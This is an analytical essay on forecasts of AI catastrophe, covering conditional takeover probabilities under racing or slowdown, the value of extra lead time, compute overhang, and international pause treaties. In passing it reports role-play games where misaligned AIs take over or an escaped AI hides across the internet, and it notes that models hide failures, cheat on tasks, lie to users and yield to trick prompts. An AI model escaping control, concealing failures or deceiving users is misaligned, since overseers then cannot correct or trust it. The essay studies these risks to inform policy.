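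Like Ana and Dev, survey respondents can give the same number and still disagree about a treaty. Suppose two researchers both answer 5%, and both think careful development would carry a 1% risk. If the first thinks there is an 80% chance of a rush, the risk from rushing must be 6%, because

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%

Suppose two researchers both put the overall risk of catastrophe at 5% and the risk under careful development at 1%. If the first thinks a rush has an 80% chance, the risk from rushing must be 6%. If the second thinks a rush has only a 20% chance, the risk from rushing must be 21%. A treaty that replaced a rush with careful development would cut the risk by five percentage points in the first researcher's view and twenty in the second's, but the survey doesn't distinguish their views. News that a treaty had failed would also move their overall estimates apart.

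The 2023 study of sceptics and worried experts has the same problem, because each person's answers reflect what they expected companies and governments to do.

Probabilities stated by famous people are even harder to use, since listeners often don't know how the speaker arrived at them. The newsletter *What Are the Odds?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2023 that there was roughly a 50% chance of AI taking over. He later gave a 10–20% chance of catastrophe within thirty years. The newsletter treats this as a change of mind, but Hinton has also said that his own impression is above 50% and that he gives 10–20% after allowing for the views of people who are less worried. The two numbers may therefore reflect the same opinion before and after that adjustment. Hinton didn't state an assumption about the race for either one.

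The next table groups the main figures by outcome. Even within a group, the definitions and deadlines differ.

| Outcome | Whose estimate, and when | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people die | Christiano, 2023 | Powerful AI exists | 20% |
| Most people die in a takeover | Christiano, 2023 | None about speed | 11% |
| AI takeover | Lifland, 2026 | Plan A | 28% |
| AI takeover | Lifland, 2026 | Race at nearly full speed | 75% |
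| AI takeover | Greenblatt, 2026 | Leading company gives up part of its lead | About 20% |
| AI takeover | Greenblatt, 2026 | Race at nearly full speed | 45% |
| AI takeover | Kokotajlo, 2026 | Leading company gives up part of its lead | About 70% |
| AI takeover | Kokotajlo, 2026 | Race at nearly full speed | 90% |
| AI takeover | Christiano, 2023 | None about speed | 22% |
| Total catastrophe | Kokotajlo, 2026 | Plan A | About 15% |
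| Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | Ord, 2020 | Humanity responds about as well as he expects | 10% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century | AI Impacts, 2023 | None | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Christiano, 2023 | Powerful AI exists | 46% |

No row in the table gives the chance of human extinction if AI is developed in a race. Newspapers reporting p(doom) usually give the chance of extinction, but the forecasters who state their conditions most carefully have tended to estimate the chance of takeover instead. Almost all the conditional figures come from people who worked on a single project, so the table can't show how much AI researchers in general think risk depends on haste.

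### Why the gap is not the effect of rushing

Lifland's probabilities for a full-speed race and for Plan A differ by 47 percentage points. Such gaps don't measure the benefit of slowing down, because frightening accidents and competent governments make agreements more likely and can also affect the risk directly. Two invented examples show how large an error treating the gap as that benefit can cause.

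Suppose alignment is hard in half of possible worlds. In those worlds, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if development is rushed and 40% if it is careful. In the other half, the risks are 20% and 10%. Hard worlds produce more frightening accidents, so governments slow development in 30% of them but in only 5% of the easy ones. Six in seven of the careful worlds are therefore hard ones.

In the other example, slowing down does not change the risk of catastrophe. Half of all worlds have competent governments and a 15% risk at any speed, and the other half have incompetent governments and a 60% risk at any speed. Competent governments reach an agreement 40% of the time, and incompetent ones 5% of the time.

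| Invented example | Risk in careful worlds | Risk in rushed worlds | Gap | Average benefit of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening evidence leads to agreement | 36% | 45% | 10 points | 25 points |
| Competent governments reach agreement | 20% | 43% | 23 points | 0 points |

A forecaster who looked only at the gap would greatly undervalue a slowdown in the first example and judge a useless policy to be excellent in the second. Both forces probably operate in reality, and nobody knows which is stronger.

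The AI Futures Project's role-playing games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems as superintelligence approaches, provide a little evidence for the first. According to Kokotajlo, about four of roughly a hundred games ended with an international agreement to shut AI development down and restart it slowly, while an escaped AI hid on computers across the internet. The players made the agreement because of the escape, so comparing these games with the rest could wrongly suggest that such agreements make escapes more likely.

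About ten other games began with the US and China having informally agreed on something like Plan A. These went much better on average. They come closer to measuring the effect of an agreement, because the organisers set it in advance instead of waiting for something to frighten the players into it. But ten games is a very small sample, the organisers favoured the plan, and whoever plays the AIs can decide whether they are misaligned.

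In about two of these games, Kokotajlo recalls, the players restricted computing power without making research transparent. They made little progress on alignment for several years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over.

Lifland's estimates fall between conditional probabilities and causal ones. He starts every plan at the same date, which removes some differences between the scenarios, but a government that would attempt Plan A still differs from one that would race. His figures seem to reflect these remaining differences. The risk is 15 percentage points lower if a company gives up part of its lead than in a full-speed race, although this lengthens the takeoff by only about five weeks. Plan A lengthens it by nearly five more years and lowers the risk by another 32 points.

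The more likely explanation seems to be that a company willing to pause at all would also be more careful in other ways, though five weeks might be unusually valuable if they came at the right moment. Plan A also changes much more than speed. Lifland expects safety researchers to do about a million person-years of work under Plan A, and only 200 in a race. A treaty that provided the same six years without funding the research would presumably achieve less than his figures suggest.

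In a 2021 survey, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came closer to asking about cause. He asked people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been *as a result of* humanity not doing enough technical safety research. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 20%. Respondents who thought alignment was hopeless, so that more research wouldn't help, should have excluded that danger from their estimates. The question still doesn't isolate the effect of haste, because humanity could do too little safety research even if AI were developed slowly.

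Forecasting platforms can ask for conditional probabilities directly. Metaculus, for example, can pair two versions of a question, one assuming an event will happen and the other assuming it won't. A pair about a US–China agreement would make forecasters state their conditions, but the gap between the two probabilities would be misleading in the same way as in the examples above. It would also be hard to reward accuracy, since no one would be alive to receive a reward after an extinction. Questions about earlier signs of trouble, such as whether an AI escapes its developer's control within two years of an agreement, would at least produce answers in time to be useful.

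Forecasters could reduce the confusion by holding the other differences constant. In the example with frightening accidents, someone could assume that alignment is hard and then estimate the risk, which would be 40% with a slowdown and 80% without one. The gap would then equal the benefit of slowing down. But people would have to agree on what makes alignment hard, and on how anyone could tell before deciding whether to slow down.

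## How much risk extra time removes, and when delay adds risk

Amodei thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels could substantially reduce the risk. Kokotajlo isn't sure ten years would be enough, and thinks they probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. Both want AI development to slow down, but Kokotajlo would see a two-year delay as only a start.

To compare such views, picture a curve with extra years along the bottom and the chance of avoiding catastrophe up the side. It is probably shaped like a stretched S, because one more year does little for a project that is nearly hopeless, and a project that is nearly certain to succeed has little left to gain. In a simple version, each extra year multiplies the odds of success by the same number, *m*. If the chance of success with no extra time is *p*, then after *t* extra years

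odds of success = *m*^*t* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The next table assumes, purely for illustration, that each year doubles the odds (*m* = 2).

| Chance of success with no extra time | With 1 extra year | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 24% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |

One extra year lowers the estimated risk by 17 percentage points for the person who starts at 50%, but by only one or two points for the others, even though all three agree about what a year of work achieves. For the pessimist, a short delay removes almost no risk, but a long one removes a great deal.

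Real forecasters disagree about both *m* and the starting point. Someone who thinks present research methods won't work would put *m* close to 1, while someone who thinks delay adds more danger than it removes would put it below 1.

### A steep curve

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why safety work would take years. One is that a misaligned system might hide its failures. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat a training run, perhaps with a different design. Four repeats of six months each would take two years, even if no one was idle. Some safety measures would themselves take time. He finds the idea of doing all this in three months absurd.

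Amodei has said less about why a year or two would help so much. thezvi complains that Amodei's second essay asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment". The theory fits Anthropic's work during its six-week delay, when, according to マイナビニュース, the company is reviewing its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. If bad behaviour comes mostly from flaws in things like these, careful engineers could remove much of it in a year or two, and the curve would rise early. Kokotajlo expects deeper problems, so his curve would rise later and keep rising for longer.

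It is also doubtful whether Amodei's measures would deliver the year he wants. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50. After the second, he revised that to 85, because Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is only 14 days. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous abilities, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants required by law would total 12–18 months, which is close to his target.

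Häggström says the driver has to stop the car. But a driver in fog can also go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. How much slowing AI development helps therefore depends on how far ahead developers can see the danger, and they would see very little of it if failures were hidden.

### A curve that stays low for years

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on alignment since long before large language models existed, and is now best known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, proposes a worldwide halt that might last decades.

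They point out that developers haven't solved problems much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Users can still find prompts that get round a model's restrictions, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. OpenAI's tests of Astra partly support this point, since about one in twelve requests designed to trick it still succeeded.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They argue for a pause of decades because they don't know how much time is needed. Governments can end a long halt early if alignment turns out to be easy, but they may be unable to extend a halt if they have prepared only for a short one.

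Scher and colleagues doubt that AI could do decades of alignment research in a few years. They think the first AI systems able to do research might not be able to solve the hardest problems quickly, and stronger systems would be more dangerous to use. Relying on AI for this research also requires systems that are already aligned, or that do useful work under safeguards even while pursuing other goals. They think each of these is unlikely on its face, and that it would be hard to be justifiably confident of either.

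They would lift the halt only after alignment researchers had spent years building a record of solving problems, and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Some people who favour a long halt also hope that by then scientists will have found ways to make humans more intelligent, so that smarter people could do the research.

### A curve that starts higher

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, thinks the world could avoid an AI takeover through luck. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he imagines a future in which the safety field never grows and never makes a surprising discovery, and he gives even this future more than a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover. By his estimate, the risk could still be high, but the chance of avoiding a takeover is well above zero without that growth or discovery.

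Karnofsky hopes that developers will first build AI of roughly human ability and find that it is easy to align, or that simple precautions are enough. For example, they might train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and have people check the best arguments. He hopes the aligned systems will then greatly outnumber the misaligned ones and help people keep control as AI improves. Safety research wouldn't have to keep pace with capabilities for long, because one cheap method that works at any level of ability, or one frightening demonstration, might change everyone's behaviour.

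He considers three objections: AI might race past human ability before anyone has aligned a human-level system, human-level ability might almost always come with dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might be able to do terrible harm even if outnumbered. He thinks each has less than a 50% chance of being right. If each had a 45% chance and they were independent, there would be about a one in six chance that all three are wrong. That wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, but someone can take every objection seriously and still not despair.

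One of his reasons for hope has weakened since 2023. He noted that the best models at the time had learned mainly by predicting human text, with only a little reinforcement learning, so they had picked up human concepts without much practice at pursuing goals. As he guessed, this has got worse, because laboratories now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train agents.

Karnofsky also objects to treating time as what matters most. He thinks better security, safety standards, relations with regulators and ordinary alignment research could all improve the odds. He suggests that even flawed efforts can help, as a mosquito net full of holes still prevents some malaria, and writes that human successes often look like "dumpster fires" from close up.

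### What is known about the slope

Nobody can directly measure how the chance of success rises with lead time, because the world gets only one attempt. In an online discussion, a supporter of Plan A's approach said that he and his colleagues were trying to survey respected researchers about this relationship. Lifland's estimates for the five plans give one person's rough version of it. He puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 25% if the takeoff lasts about a year and 72% if it lasts about six. The odds therefore rise from 0.33 to 2.6, which is equivalent to multiplying them by 1.5 for each of the five extra years.

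In another online debate, a researcher who put the risk of takeover at only 30% estimated that a well-timed two-year pause would cut it by a third to a half. That would multiply the odds of success by 1.3 to 1.6 for each year of the pause. He and Lifland disagree widely about the overall risk but seem to agree quite closely about how much a year would reduce it. But both figures are guesses, and both assume that people would use the time well, which players in some of the AI Futures Project's games failed to do.

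We learn more from today's models about faults that tests can detect than about faults that models hide. Even for detectable faults, the tests of Astra gave conflicting results on whether weeks of extra work had made it safer.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to estimate how much work remains. It starts from a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, on which alignment could be as hard as making steam engines safe, carrying out the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The essay then compares person-years of effort.

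| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years |

The essay's guess is that alignment is 10–20% finished, which would make it harder than steam engine safety but probably easier than Apollo. If researchers have done about 10,000 person-years of work, the middle of the range, another 40,000–90,000 remain. Lifland's figure of 200 person-years of safety research in a race would cover at most 0.5% of that, while his figure of a million under Plan A would be more than ten times the remaining work.

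These numbers are uncertain. Chatbots produced the estimates of effort, and two chatbots' estimates for AI safety differed by a factor of two or more. The fraction completed is a personal judgement, and such judgements can be badly wrong early on. Rocketry had also received about 10,000 person-years of work by 1950, and most informed people then would have been astonished to learn that a Moon landing would come in less than twenty years and take more than three million person-years of work. And if alignment needs an idea that nobody has had yet, as P versus NP probably does, adding up person-years is little help in predicting when that idea will come. The essay calls this unlikely, because safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another, as it did in aviation and nuclear power.

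### Work that AI can't hurry

Kokotajlo's doubts that a decade would be enough to solve alignment apply to human researchers. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years, though it is unclear why they would need that long.

Some work takes calendar time however much labour is available. A large training run can go only as fast as its chips allow. Governments have to draft laws and agree on them. People must decide what to study, supervise the AI researchers and check their results, at least until they have good reason to trust them. The record of success that MIRI wants to see would, by definition, take years to build.

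Suppose a research programme would take people *T* years, that a share *h* of it needs calendar time, and that AI does the rest *s* times as fast. If the parts have to follow one another, the programme takes

*T* × [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*]

If *T* is ten years and *s* is 100, a programme that is 20% calendar time takes just over two years, and one that is 5% takes seven months. The programme fits into three months only if the calendar share is about 1.5% or less. Making the AI researchers ten times faster again would save less than a month in the 20% case, because nearly all the remaining time is calendar time, which they can't speed up.

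Amodei and Kokotajlo could therefore both be right. A problem that would take unaided humans more than a decade might take one or two years with AI, if the AIs doing the research are trustworthy. A pause that keeps those AIs from working would lose most of that benefit.

The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. The researcher who put takeover risk at 30% would wait until AI can automate all the work that safety needs, then hold general ability at that level for two years. Companies could keep selling products and making existing models cheaper. Without a pause, he expects this stage to last perhaps a few months, with around 7% of effort going to alignment. A pause would make it about ten times longer, and he thinks up to 70% of effort could go to alignment, so the total alignment work would grow roughly a hundredfold.

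He would require at least two and a half years between AI that matches the best human researchers and AI that is far beyond them, unless alignment had clearly been solved. This ought to appeal to people who expect a slow takeoff, since the rule would not require any slowdown if they were right, but someone would have to judge in time whether progress was slow enough.

His opponent in the debate, who put the chance of extinction from AI within thirty years at about 4%, doubted that even a year's pause would help. He argued that safety researchers learn from building and using new systems, so a pause would deprive them of that information. This is a good objection to pausing everything in 2023, but a weaker one to pausing late in a fast takeoff, because a takeoff lasting a few months would leave researchers no time to learn from each system before the next one arrived.

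### Chips that pile up during a pause

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported an open letter calling for the ability to pace automated AI research. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* identifies three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and being able to slow it down is a good remedy. Someone could accept that the danger is serious and near but still reject the remedy if they think delay would make the eventual transition worse.

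The best-known reason to think delay can add risk is compute overhang, which means that chips pile up during a pause and make a later race faster. Kokotajlo thinks a race that followed a failed agreement might use ten or a hundred times as much compute.

Under Cotra's rule, research speed grows with the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. Ten times as many chips therefore make research about three times as fast, or ten times as fast if they also run ten times as many AI researchers. A takeoff that would have lasted a year then takes between five weeks and four months. With a hundred times as many chips, it takes between four days and five weeks. If chips accumulated during a long pause and the pause collapsed at the wrong moment, there could be less time for the most important safety work than with no pause.

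OpenAI's leaders used this argument in 2023 to defend moving quickly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains that a leading laboratory might do better to use all available computing power as it appears, so that AI improves steadily, without sudden jumps. But the argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan for $500 billion of new data centres, because building more chips adds to the overhang if anyone pauses later and shortens timelines if nobody does.

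A reader of that essay used invented numbers to argue for haste. If alignment is very hard, the chance of survival is 0% if companies hurry and 1% if they don't. If alignment is only tricky and overhang matters a great deal, hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Someone who thinks both worlds equally likely would prefer to hurry, because the average chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% with delay. But the example depends on delay hardly helping when alignment is hard, which Kokotajlo disputes. If delay raised survival in the hard world to 50%, the average with delay would be 27.5%, slightly better than with hurrying.

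Another reader estimated that a six-month pause in 2023 would leave about three months less time later, since better algorithms matter roughly as much as better hardware and a pause stops only algorithmic progress. The pause would then be worthwhile unless a later month was worth more than two early ones. A third reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as earlier time. On these figures, pausing in 2023 would have lost more than it gained. This objection doesn't apply to a pause that begins once takeoff is under way, and METR's findings suggest that takeoff is close, if it hasn't already begun.

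Plan A deals with overhang by making new data centres easy to destroy. Each country would hold a kill switch for the other's new sites, or the sites would be located where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the chips they had added since it began and return to roughly where they started.

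Destroying the new data centres would remove the extra hardware but not what researchers had learned, and Plan A requires laboratories to publish their research. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work and AI produces most of what people buy, so destroying the data centres would also destroy most of the economy. That would give leaders a powerful reason to keep the agreement, but they might also doubt that their rival would ever carry out the destruction. Limiting chip production from the start would leave less to destroy, but would make everyone poorer in the meantime.

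### Rivals, hidden projects and agreements that fray

A developer that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined the pause but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, they think the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. In Gan's model, though, when one developer slows down, its rivals also slow down somewhat.

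One argument for building AGI early is weaker than it was in 2023. The leading laboratories were then few, Western and unusually worried about safety, so it seemed better for them to get there before others joined. Chinese developers are now within a year of the frontier, and the most worried of the Western laboratories have withdrawn or weakened safety promises. An agreement might still be easier to reach now than in ten years, but that is a reason to negotiate soon rather than to build quickly.

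Even a good agreement may only postpone the danger. Carl Shulman, one of the authors of *Racing to the precipice*, has pointed out how quickly a small defector could catch up. If effective computing power, which combines better chips, more chips and better algorithms, grows by a factor *g* each year, a project with 1/*R* of the leader's resources reaches the leader's present position after

ln *R* / ln *g* years

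With *R* = 16 and *g* = 4, this takes two years. A project with the 1.5% of chips that Plan A's inspectors might miss would need three years. Plan A is meant to last more than ten years.

But an agreement can lower *g*. A hidden project can't easily buy more chips if both governments track the factories, and it progresses more slowly if researchers elsewhere aren't discovering better algorithms for it to use. If *g* fell to 1.3, the same hidden project would take about 16 years to catch up. How long an agreement can last depends much more on how fast a secret project can grow than on whether inspectors find 98% or 99% of the chips.

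Scher and colleagues at MIRI would restrict research as well as computing power, because the computing power needed to reach a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a limit on training runs would have to become 243 times stricter after five years and about 59,000 times stricter after ten, and eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. A single invention can also remove years of safety margin at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing power as two average years of progress. The team admits that banning research is normally a bad idea and would try to keep the ban narrow.

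They also foresee that, late in a halt, a government that suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first. The agreement would then bring back the race it was supposed to prevent, and the government would have worse information about its opponent.

### What else happens while the world waits

Forethought, a research organisation, has asked how good the future would probably be if AI automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its researchers expect the risk of an AI takeover to be lower on the later dates, because there would be more money and knowledge by then and takeoff would probably be slower. But delay could also add risk, because today's models learn from human writing and so start with a good grasp of what people value, and models built with a later method might not.

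Two of the researchers then estimated the chance that, if the world avoids takeover, it also avoids losing most of the future's potential value in other ways. The table gives one researcher's detailed figures, each of which assumes that the rows above it have gone well.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% |
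| The people with influence have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Society reflects well and combines its values well | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |
| All four, by the other researcher's estimates | 4% | 7% | 4% |

(Forethought prints 14% for the first researcher's total in 2045, but the four figures multiply to about 16%.)

Both researchers think 2035 would be better than 2027 or 2045. In 2027, a sudden takeoff would make it easier for a few people to seize power. By 2045, they think China is more likely to lead, and they expect an authoritarian government with a decisive advantage to use it badly. Delay from 2027 to 2035 could therefore improve the future, but another ten years could undo the gain. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 50% in 2027, 60% in 2035 and 65% in 2045 (invented numbers), the overall chance of a very good future, using the first researcher's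 estimates, would be about 10%, 16% and 10%.

Forethought calls this a rough note, and the researchers describe some of the figures as guesses they can't fully explain. The note also compares dates at which AI might arrive without any agreement. A treaty that held the US and China at the same level would remove much of the reason for the low 2045 figures, because neither country would be ahead.

The table does help address the worry that other dangers continue during a delay. Pandemics and wars can happen in any year, and powerful AI might eventually prevent them. But the first researcher thinks that waiting from 2027 to 2045 adds only two percentage points to such risks, or about 0.11 points a year. At that rate, the added risk would outweigh the benefits of a slowdown only if the slowdown were very ineffective.

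A larger cost is that people die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. The researcher with the 30% estimate considered what this would mean for someone who cares only about people alive today. He treated a takeover as about as bad as three fifths of them dying, and supposed that a year's delay does as much harm as the deaths of 0.5%. If a year removes a fraction *f* of the takeover risk, it is worth waiting when

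0.30 × 0.6 × *f* > 0.005, or *f* > 2.8%

His opponent puts the chance of extinction lower, at 4%. On that estimate, a year's delay must remove about an eighth of the risk to justify the same losses, which is more than four times the share required on the higher estimate. He doubts that a year would remove nearly that much.

The opponent also feared that governments would need so much power to enforce a pause that the world would become less free. The reply is that a fast takeoff would probably concentrate power even more, because outsiders would have no time to notice and resist. Scher and colleagues think that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. A short slowdown needs far less surveillance than a thirty-year ban on research, so this objection is stronger against MIRI's plan than against a two-year pause.

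### A long halt or a controlled slowdown?

Supporters of Plan A and MIRI's treaty agree that the US and China have to stop the race together, but they disagree about where AI development should stop. Plan A lets AI improve under supervision until it is as good as top human experts, then uses it for alignment research. MIRI would stop before AI can automate AI research at all. Once AI can do that, its team argues, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive rules.

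The main question is whether people can get useful alignment work out of AI much more capable than today's while keeping it under control. Plan A's supporters think this is plausible. Those who want a longer halt expect any system able to do the hard parts of the research would already be too dangerous to trust with that work.

How long an agreement can last matters nearly as much. The Plan A supporter who mentioned the survey said that in his group's war games, agreements of this kind often break down. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. At 2% a year, the chances are 82% and 55%. If collapse is likely, having capable AI work on alignment from early on is better than spending the same years on human research alone, provided the AI is under control.

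He also criticised MIRI's treaty for having no plan for how it would end, and for slowing safety research that needs new models. A defender of the halt replied that the treaty's governing body could approve new systems once developers had made a convincing safety case. The Plan A supporter thought this would make the treaty similar to Plan A. But he accepted that if people couldn't control the stronger systems, Plan A should fall back on making humans more intelligent. Kokotajlo's version of Plan A lets the pause continue until alignment is solved.

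It isn't clear which plan would win support more easily. Governments would have to give up more under a halt, but Plan A would require voters to accept the automation of most jobs within about ten years. The defender of the halt argued that the choice could wait, because both plans begin with tracking chips and reaching smaller agreements, and a government that had carried out all of Plan A would need only two or three more steps to reach a complete halt. But the choice can wait only if governments take the early steps soon, because MIRI's preferred stopping point will have passed if a company automates AI research before governments can stop it.
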